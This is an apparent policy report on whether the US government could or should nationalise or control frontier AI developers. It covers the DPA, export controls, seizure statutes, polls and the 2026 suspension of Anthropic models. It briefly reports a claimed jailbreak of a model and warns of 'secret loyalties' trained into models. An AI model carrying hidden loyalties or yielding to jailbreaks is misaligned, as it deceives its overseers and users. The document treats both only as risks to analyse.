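A chief executive who misused AGI would face tax inspectors, prosecutors and, as a last resort, soldiers, but a president already commands these people, and with AGI he might no longer need their cooperation. A developer that can refuse him is therefore an outside check on his power, perhaps the last one, and nationalising the developer would remove that check.

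Aschenbrenner answers that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that Americans guard against this with laws, courts and norms that have lasted for hundreds of years, not by letting private companies keep their own nuclear arsenals. He gives the example of generals who refuse illegal orders. But generals can stop a coup because armies consist of people, whom AI could replace. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point about companies in a footnote, where he says that a chief executive bent on a coup would not need his employees' cooperation because AI would already have automated most of their jobs. By the same reasoning, a president would not need his generals' cooperation for a coup if AI had replaced the people in the army.

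Companies can also be dangerous. The East India Company, a London trading firm, conquered much of India with its own army, which by the early nineteenth century outnumbered Britain's. Parliament needed decades to bring the company under control, and the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a revolt. A developer with superintelligence might become dangerous much faster. But until the developer has turned the technology into weapons, a government can cut off its electricity and arrest its directors, who can't do either to the government. During that period, private ownership is the easier mistake to correct, because legislators can still nationalise the company, whereas citizens who want to reverse a nationalisation have to persuade the government to give up the technology. The length of that period depends on how fast AI improves, and officials who waited too long would face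 a company they could no longer coerce.

### One project or several

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, so the companies might keep their shareholders. He calls this mainly a forecast, but he also argues that nothing else would work. He thinks competing companies would rush through the most dangerous stage, when someone may have to delay a training run for three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, and that regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week.

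In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say their best guess is that merging Western AGI development into one project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They call this very uncertain.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, but its teams might still race one another, and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition also has benefits, since rivals look for flaws in one another's models and publish safety research to seem responsible. Pooling all Western chips could give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause later. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Politicians who had justified the project as a race against China would also find it hard to halt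 it at the critical moment.

The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to break into and can expect the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and perhaps earlier, and a very large project has many people and buildings to watch.

Hadshar and Davidson find much less to offset the concentration of power. No competitor would have the expertise to expose malpractice or detect a secret loyalty trained into a model. The project would have little reason to sell its most advanced systems, so everyone outside it would be weaker relative to those inside. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several developers could, because the president has limited time. A plotter in office or a foreign intelligence service would need to seize or infiltrate only one organisation.

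Hadshar and Davidson's disagreement with Aschenbrenner rests on a few premises. He thinks security at private companies is hopeless; they see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several companies, though they admit they are not experts. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, but they ask what would concretely stop a central project from ignoring such checks once it had enormous power. They also put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people in their field do. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could reasonably accept more concentration of power in exchange for a less hurried project.

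AGI development may end up in a single project anyway, but the economics do not require it. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. A leader that automated its research and moved far ahead of its competitors would be harder to deal with. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring it to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model, which would limit its lead.

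### Control without a takeover

*Soft Nationalization* calls the idea of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive" for an industry with more than a trillion dollars of private funding. In its alternative account, officials add one control after another as their worries about national security grow. They have specific goals, such as keeping the technology from China, and can usually achieve them without owning a company.

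*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* also disputes the analogy, arguing that most military technologies did not resemble the bomb. It asks which hard step in making AGI the United States could stop China from reproducing. The software that firms wrap around a model to help it reason is a poor candidate, because a few engineers can build it in months. If the hard step is making chips and building huge data centres, export controls would protect much of the American lead, and taking over the developers would add less than Aschenbrenner supposes.

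Events up to the autumn of 2026 fit gradual control better than a merger. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary, non-binding commitment at the White House. Anton Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* describes an administration that asks developers to involve it in security decisions, with no law behind the request. The developers agree, partly because they fear what officials would otherwise come up with. This may be the least accountable form of control, since courts have no order to review and Congress has no statute to amend. Leicht also thinks it could last, because a government that controls the chips and the best models can use those models to watch for anyone building a competitor.

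### The quarrel over ownership

Sanders's article gave votes and board seats to the federal government. Under the bill he introduced on 18 June 2026, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the public's votes, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would hinder a president who wanted to use the shares for his own purposes, provided he could not dismiss them. But one body would still hold half of every large AI company, so control would again be concentrated. Fortune (2026) considers the bill unlikely to become law and points out that the fund is supposed to pay every American a dividend, although OpenAI and Anthropic make no profit.

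Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take over AI companies without compensating their owners. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, his essay of 30 October 2026, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs nobody can trust. He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who gives AI a better than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade, and he considers it nihilistic to keep building it. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* he rejected that reading and said the government could use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies. The Fifth Amendment's requirement of compensation is an obstacle to this plan. The Act also suits his purposes poorly, because he objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, and the Act gives its powers to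 the president, who runs that state.

Others on the left want less centralised public ownership. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), the economist Peter Dorman proposes purpose trusts, which would run AI for stated public goals and put profit second. Different trusts could have different priorities, so no single office would direct them all.

Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute article against nationalisation, would reject all of these schemes. He argues that markets discover which ideas work, while officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms, designs and uses deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. *Thanks, Sam, But We Already Have a Stake in OpenAI*, published in the conservative magazine Commonplace, argues that the government already has a claim on more than 20 per cent of corporate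 profits, whichever companies earn them, and can raise the rate. Holding shares in OpenAI would instead make the government want OpenAI to beat its competitors.

Taxes are a good way to share the wealth, as Sanders wants, but they give the public no control over what AI companies do. *Reason* notes that the right and the left both ask for shares, board seats and vetoes, the right for national security and the left for democracy. It argues that such control is unnecessary, citing how teenagers left Facebook just when politicians had declared its dominance permanent. The Facebook comparison supports that argument only if leads in AI stay small.

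Alex Karp, who heads the military software company Palantir, has predicted nationalisation without recommending it. Futurism reported that he told a technology summit in early 2026 that an industry that threatens white-collar jobs and snubs the military should expect it. According to Il Foglio, he said on CNBC in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were courting government intervention to shift their legal liabilities and shore up their finances. His book calls for partnership between the state and the software industry, and Palantir makes much of its money from such partnerships.

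### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans do not seem to trust either side much. In a June 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 per cent of voters saw big tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47 per cent chose big government, compared with 35 and 58 per cent in 2019. Trust in the government also seems to depend on who is in office. Under a Republican president, Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

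*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports the poll closest to the subject. It surveyed 1,976 American adults online on 25 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Fifty-three per cent thought developers should be free to rule out uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while 29 per cent thought the military must get full access. Forty-five per cent opposed using emergency laws to force compliance, and 35 per cent supported it. The wording of the question about restrictions favours the companies, because it names two alarming uses and offers full access as the alternative.

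People can support a company's right to refuse and still favour regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026 that asked whether government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Sixty-five per cent said too little and 8 per cent said too much.

Poll results on ownership vary. TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors* reports 69 per cent support for a public fund holding half of the big AI companies, and 64 per cent when the survey tied the fund to Sanders. But a CNBC poll that Opinion Today (2026) listed in July found voters wary of government ownership in companies. Perhaps a fund that pays dividends sounds better than a government that owns firms, though Sanders's bill involves both. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*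 (2026) let 1,000 adults choose any of seven policies. The most popular, at 39.9 per cent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend, which would give people money without giving the government control. All these polls measure opinions about jobs, chatbots and a contract dispute, so they are a weak guide to what people would want if AI could replace soldiers.

### Several developers under public law

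Some of these dangers are smaller if there are several developers and the law binds both them and the officials who deal with them. If one company refuses to sell to the state, the state can then buy from another, and no official holds every model. Congress set a precedent in 1954, when it opened nuclear power to private industry but only under federal licence. Leicht wants to divide control over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside parties. Hadshar and Davidson sketch a hybrid in which a central project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them.

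Congress would have to settle the contested uses, because as long as each company writes its own limits, the government can look for the most compliant supplier. A statute forbidding warrantless AI surveillance of citizens, for example, would bind every developer and agency and answer the complaint about unelected executives. Congress would also need staff with the clearance and training to examine what the best models can do. The Common Dreams article proposes a federal licence for any frontier developer that sells shares to the public, with independent evaluation before a model's release and a power to pause training that no contract can override. It says administrations must not use the licence to extract favours such as unrestricted military access. Any licence carries that risk, so the criteria would have to be public and narrow.

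The executive branch would have to put its demands in writing and cite the law that authorizes each one. It would protect developers against theft without directing them, which probably means keeping the agency that guards the weights separate from the agencies that buy and use the models. It would have to buy from more than one developer even when a single supplier was cheaper.

Judges would need to act within days, because a ruling a year later cannot reliably take back model weights that an agency has already copied. They would have to examine classified evidence themselves instead of accepting an official's word that security required an order. They would also need to be just as ready to act against a company that hid what it was doing with its best model.

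The developers would have to remain separate, which rules out the merger that Aschenbrenner expects. They would also have to obey final judgments they disliked and admit inspectors to look for secret loyalties. A developer far ahead of the rest would have to sell access to something close to its best model.

This arrangement could still fail if one faction controlled the presidency and Congress and the courts gave way. The law would then permit whatever the president wanted. Regulation is also slow, as Aschenbrenner complains, and if AI accelerates as sharply as he expects, the rules that matter will be those already in force. Common Dreams finds that the United States has no licensing of frontier AI, no compulsory independent testing before release and no legal authority to halt a dangerous project.

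## What the US government can order, buy or block

In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models off the market. The letter relied on export controls, one of several older powers that officials can use against an AI developer. Congress created most of these powers to deal with steel mills, radio stations and inventors. They let the government demand goods, cut off customers, take over plants or impose secrecy, but none clearly lets it force a company to build a different model.

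### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president his broadest power over what a company does. He can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a government contract and perform it before any other. His allocation power also lets him decide who gets which goods, services and facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

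A priority order for an AI model would put the government ahead of other customers for the same product. Agencies regularly place such orders, for software as well as weapons, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein treats this power as well established in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Compelled contracts and allocation are largely untested. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented how rarely it has done so since. The main exception is the coronavirus pandemic, when two administrations redirected medical supplies.

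Under the Defense Production Act, the president can place an order with one company if he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. To control a material's general distribution among civilians, he must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) applies this second requirement to single-company orders too, but the Act's text ties it to distribution controls, so an order to a single AI developer might not need to meet it.

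Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order can go to prison for a year and be fined up to $10,000. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. A company that obeys is immune from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays as a result, and this immunity is one of the few parts of the Act with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

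Title VII of the Act lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and refusal carries the same maximum penalty. President Biden's 2023 reporting rules for AI developers, which covered training runs, model weights and safety tests, rested on this title, not Title I. Such reports would help an official planning more drastic action, who would need to know where the weights are and which data centres can run them.

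Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed moving the date to 11 December. In early September, President Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended the government's defence production authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). He used the Act again on 22 October to finance oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

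The Act could still lapse in December, as it did in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with a priority rating, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably place new orders under rated contracts they already have. A developer with no rated contract would therefore be safer than one already supplying the military.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could then use the priority powers only to address a natural disaster, a public health emergency or a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict him. It might not restrict him much, because he declares national emergencies himself, and presidents have done so dozens of times since 1976.

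### An existing product or a new one

If the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to order the same Claude that other customers get, on the same terms, Anthropic would have little ground for refusing. But the Pentagon might want Claude without the usage policy, a version retrained to drop its refusals, or a copy of the weights. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act could compel Anthropic to provide these.

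Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security read the Defense Production Act broadly, as letting the government make a company accept a contract for something it does not normally produce. Baker replies that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". His position is supported by the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts are reluctant to read vague statutory language as a grant of vast power. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. But Rozenshtein points out that the doctrine is weaker here than in most cases, because Congress plainly did intend the Act to let presidents give orders to industry.

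The Commerce Department's regulations partly support Baker. A company may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This exception could protect a developer that keeps its best model for internal research. But the Commerce Department can override all these exceptions, so the executive branch can both place an order and remove the company's grounds for rejecting it.

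The usage policy raises the closest legal question. The government would argue that Claude without the policy is the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, sold under a different contract. Anthropic would argue that the policy is part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without one. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, says neither argument is "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the Act's sweeping language on allocation favours the government. A developer that had already waived its policy for another customer would have a weaker case.

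Retraining looks much more like a new product. The government can argue from the Act's text, which includes the development of critical technology in its definition of services. But judges were sceptical in 2016 when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, although the FBI relied on a weaker statute. Joel Dodge, an expert on the Act quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, write that the threat to use the Act to redesign a model's safeguards is probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

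An order to retrain a model would also be hard to enforce. A judge would struggle to tell whether a company's researchers had really tried to remove the model's refusals without damaging the rest of it, which is harder to verify than the delivery of a thousand ventilators. The order might also be unconstitutional compelled speech, a question the courts have not settled.

The Act defines materials to include products and technical information connected with their use, so the government could argue that it can demand a model's weights. A developer that only sells access over the internet could answer that it has never supplied weights to anyone. That answer would be less convincing from a company that installs its model in customers' own secure data centres. An agency that held the weights could retrain the model itself, without needing a court to decide whether the company must do so.

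Bullock expects a developer in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, because open refusal risks prosecution. This approach can work when the government demands a continuing service, since the company can withdraw the service if it wins. If the government demands model weights, the judge would have to act before the company hands them over.

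The government may not need to win any of these arguments. Baker observes that just having a power can give it enough leverage to get results by consultation. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but issued no order, and within days the administration had apparently chosen a supply chain risk designation instead, Lawfare reported.

### Seizing plants and networks

The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's history of the statute. A president can now use the Act to demand a company's output but not to take the company, which is a further problem for Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate AI companies under it.

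A less familiar law, section 3816 of title 50 of the US Code, does permit seizure. It comes from the 1948 statute on the military draft, and applies when the president decides that national security requires prompt delivery of articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for the atomic energy programme. He can place a compulsory order with any plant able to produce them. If the owner refuses, or fails to supply the right kind or quality, the president can take immediate possession of the plant and have a government agency run it. The owner receives fair compensation, but anyone who wilfully refuses to give the order priority faces up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The section has no expiry date and does not require a declared emergency.

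Its wording fits AI badly. A data centre may well be a "facility", but the section covers only articles and materials, and access to a model running in a data centre is a service. The developer's lawyers would also argue that Congress can't have authorised a model exclusively for the armed forces if millions of civilians use it. The government would have a better case if Congress had paid for a model built specially for the military and the developer then declined to deliver it.

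Under section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who has proclaimed a war or a threat of war can close any facility for wire communication or put it under a government department, with compensation to its owner. For radio stations, a proclamation of national emergency is enough. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be imprisoned for up to a year, and a company that does so can be fined $5,000. If internet cables count as wire communication, which lawyers have disputed for years, the president could disconnect a developer from its customers. The section would not require the developer to hand over or change a model.

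### Foreign customers, foreign staff and Fable 5

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have any interest. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. He could then, for example, stop a developer from taking investment from a Gulf state or renting computers to a Chinese firm. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. But the Act permits confiscation only of certain foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack, so it would not let him take over an American company.

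The executive branch can control exports without declaring an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it require a licence to export sensitive items, and the Commerce Department runs the licensing system. The criminal penalties are as severe as those under the emergency powers act, and the department can also bar a violator from exporting at all. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country.

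Officials can act against one company without first publishing a rule. In 2022 and again in 2025, the department told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export particular chips to China. Companies have few ways to challenge such a letter, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute most businesses use to sue federal agencies. They can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department has exceeded its statutory authority.

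Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. Lutnick told Dario Amodei that the company would need a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The restriction applied everywhere outside the United States and to every foreign person inside it. By late that night, Anthropic had shut off both models for all its customers.

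CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check which users were foreign. The order therefore led to a wider suspension than it required. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, concludes that AI companies now need to consider how to establish their users' nationality. A developer that could do so might have kept serving its American customers.

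The two sides disagree about whether the models were dangerous enough to justify this. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had found a way past the model's safeguards. The official added that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

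Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the jailbroken model was Fable 5 and calls the problem minor. By its account, someone asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and the model found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, can do the same. It also concedes that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and argues that the government's standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this assessment, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern that outsiders could use to check it.

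Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their models for testing before release. The order explicitly avoided a licensing system because his adviser David Sacks believed licences would favour the biggest companies. The letter still imposed a licence on a single company that had refused a request. Anthropic says in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

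Anthropic could also have made the legal argument that using its model remotely is not an export. Its customers send questions to a model on Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but they never receive a copy of the weights. Commerce Department guidance has long suggested that using software remotely is not an export of that software. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. The argument is weaker for foreign employees who work with the weights themselves. But Anthropic complied within hours, and a court would have needed days to issue even a preliminary ruling.

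The ban on foreign employees may be the most powerful part of such an order. American AI companies recruit many of their researchers abroad, and a developer whose foreign staff cannot access its newest model will have trouble training the next one. The government can't use export controls to make a company build anything, but it can offer a conditional licence to a company that is losing revenue and research time every day.

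### Secrecy orders, surveillance and copying

The government can impose secrecy on a developer that applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies inspect sensitive applications, and if an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation but faces up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. A developer can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, and AI companies already keep many of their best training methods as trade secrets.

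Surveillance orders are harder to avoid. The FBI can send a company a *national security letter*, which demands basic records about a user of a communications service without a judge's prior approval. The FBI can forbid the company to reveal the letter by certifying that disclosure would cause one of several specified harms, such as damage to an investigation. Officials need a court order to obtain the content of conversations. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a secret court can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent and require a company to provide the technical help needed to carry it out discreetly. Companies can challenge these demands, but largely in sealed proceedings, and a company that defies a court order risks being held in contempt.

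Officials could use these powers to learn what particular people ask an AI model. It would be harder to use them to change the model, because the developer's assistance has to serve an authorised search or wiretap. But if the government took a step towards capture by pressing a developer to build a permanent way to monitor its users, a gag order might prevent employees from warning anyone.

Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, if the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, uses a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. An agency that already had a copy of a developer's weights could therefore run them, and the developer's patents and copyrights would entitle it only to money. The statute gives the agency no right to obtain a copy, and it does not mention trade secrets,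 which are probably a developer's main legal protection for its weights.

### Control by contract, shares and promises

A developer gives up some freedom when it signs a government contract. The lawyer Roland Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause in federal contracts obliges the company to keep working while it contests an official's decision. Commercial contracts seldom contain a similar clause. A contractor that stops work also damages its record of past performance, which officials consult when they award later contracts. The Pentagon buys some AI through more flexible agreements that do not automatically include the disputes clause, so a developer may be able to keep it out through negotiation.

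Pentagon guidance from August 2025 goes further, telling officials who buy AI systems to seek the intellectual property rights needed to maintain and upgrade them, possibly without the original developer. The military has reasons unrelated to AI for wanting these rights, since for decades it has lacked the technical data to maintain some of its aircraft and vehicles as it wished. But a developer that licensed its model on these terms might give the government rights that the government could not clearly demand under the Defense Production Act, including the right to retrain the model.

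The government's largest stake in the chip industry gives it few formal powers. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of promised subsidies into 9.9 per cent of Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters. Trump had applied more effective pressure two weeks earlier by publicly demanding that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. After Tan went to the White House, he kept his job and the government got its shares.

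That month, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. This was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. But the companies wanted the licences and had no reason to sue. The deal is a better warning to AI developers than Intel's, because it suggests that officials can trade a security restriction for something unrelated to security.

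In June 2026 Trump said he would invite 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", possibly in shares. OpenAI reportedly offered a 5 per cent stake in itself, which would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), interprets such offers as payment to a president who might otherwise attack the companies. His article is a polemic and does not prove that the companies were threatened. But a company can want to please the president without being threatened, particularly after seeing what happened to Anthropic in June.

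The agreement that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Common Dreams. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of this gives the government a vote or a veto. The commitment is voluntary, but if a company publicly promises an audit and then skips it, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the broken promise as a deceptive business practice.

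Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he called a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton is an awkward choice to police the companies that supply the best models, because he supervises agencies that want to use them. The accord gives him no power to punish a company, but he can speak to officials who have that power under the statutes.

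A section of the Defense Production Act can also give voluntary agreements a firmer legal basis. It lets companies cooperate with the government on plans for national defence, and those that join a plan get a defence against antitrust claims. Trump invoked it in June 2026 to speed up weapons production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers might welcome this antitrust protection if they wanted to agree on common safeguards or a pause, though officials would have to approve the plan and could shape its terms.

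An investigation puts pressure on a company even if it finds nothing, because the company must pay lawyers, divert managers and disclose the matter to investors while it continues. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and written answers without first alleging that anyone broke the law. In January 2024 it sent such demands to Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors and partners, as part of a study of competition in AI. The government often has good reasons for such inquiries, which makes an improper one hard to recognise.

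Delay hurts a company most when it is about to raise money. Anthropic is preparing a sale of shares that could bring in more than $100 billion, Common Dreams reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission cannot block the sale just because it considers the business dangerous, but it can delay the sale while it asks for better disclosure. The Common Dreams article calls for such a delay for the sake of safety. An administration that wanted unrestricted military access to Claude could use the same delay to press for it, and might not have to put the demand in writing.

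### Speed, secrecy and control compared

The ratings in the table are rough judgments, based on the text of the statutes and on how officials have used them.

| Power | Speed | Secrecy | Degree of control over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Defense Production Act) | Days to weeks | Partial; details may be classified | Low: the government gets the existing product first |
| Compelled contract or allocation (same Act) | Weeks, longer if the company sues | Partial | Medium to high, depending on whether courts allow new terms, retraining or a demand for weights |
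| Information demand (same Act) | Weeks | High for the company's data | Low |
| Plant seizure (50 U.S.C. 3816) | Fast once the company refuses an order | Low | High over buildings and computers, but doubtful for AI services |
| Communications powers (47 U.S.C. 606) | Immediate after a proclamation | Low | High over network links, none over the model's design |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Days | Low | Medium: foreign money, partners and customers |
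| Export controls | Hours | Medium; officials need not publish the letter or their reasons | High power to block, little power to compel |
| Invention secrecy order | Months, after a patent application | High | Low |
| Surveillance order with a gag | Days | Very high | Low over the model, high over access to particular users' data |
| Use of patents and copyrights (28 U.S.C. 1498) | Immediate if the agency has a copy | Medium | None over the company, which loses the power to stop the use |
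| Contract terms | Months to negotiate, then immediate | Medium | Low to high, depending on the rights sold |
| Ownership stake | Weeks to months | Low | Depends on votes, board seats and vetoes |
| White House accord | Immediate to sign, slow to carry out | Low | Low on paper |
| Investigation or delayed share sale | Begins in days, can last years | Medium | Indirect, and greatest when the company needs money |

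## What US law protects a private AI developer from

A developer can defeat an official demand in court only if the demand breaks a legal rule and a judge acts in time. A few of these rules can stop an order. Others entitle the company only to money or a hearing, which helps little when officials can copy what they want in an afternoon.

### A president acting without Congress

On 8 April 1952, a few hours before a planned national steel strike, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and he believed a stoppage would endanger them. The companies' presidents kept running the mills, but now for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

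A Justice Department lawyer told the trial judge that courts were powerless to control the president in an emergency, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The judge disagreed, and on 30 April he issued an *injunction*, a court order, requiring the government to stop holding the mills. An appeals court suspended the order the same day, so the government kept the mills for another month. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

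Hugo Black's majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) holds that a president can take private property only if Congress or the Constitution gives him the power. In 1947, Congress had rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes. Two statutes did allow seizures, but President Truman had not met their conditions, and his lawyers called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". His powers as commander in chief also did not let him take over factories at home to keep production going.

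Judges now rely more on a separate opinion by a justice who agreed with the result. Jackson (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, divided presidential actions into three categories:

1. **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him faces a heavy burden.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result depends more on events than on legal theory.
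3. **The action conflicts with the will of Congress.** The president's power is at its lowest, and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already set procedures for taking over plants and Truman had used none of them. An AI developer would make the same argument, since Congress has said when the government may compel supplies and let the general power to requisition property expire in 1953. The government would reply that the case falls in the twilight zone because Congress has never considered model weights. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' claims against Iran, largely because Congress had long tolerated such settlements. The developer's argument seems stronger, since presidents have no comparable history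 of taking companies' trade secrets.

### Money for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. A developer that relies on this clause is therefore usually arguing about how much the government must pay.

In May 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. It held the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October, and the mine lost $36,128.96. A lower court awarded the company $2,241.26, the part of the loss caused by a wage increase the government had imposed, and in April 1951 the Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority said that a government running a business must bear the business's losses. The fifth, Stanley Reed, thought an owner deserved nothing for losses it would have suffered anyway. His view matters for AI because frontier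 developers lose a lot of money. If the government took one over for six months, it might owe nothing for most of the losses, though it could still owe the reasonable value of using the company's data centres and models.

The government had made its control of the mines obvious by flying American flags over them and putting up placards reading "United States Property!" A developer whose executives take instructions from officials by telephone would find it harder to prove a taking. A shutdown order may not count as a taking. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the war, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. By that reasoning, Anthropic would struggle to get compensation for the days when export controls kept its models off the market.

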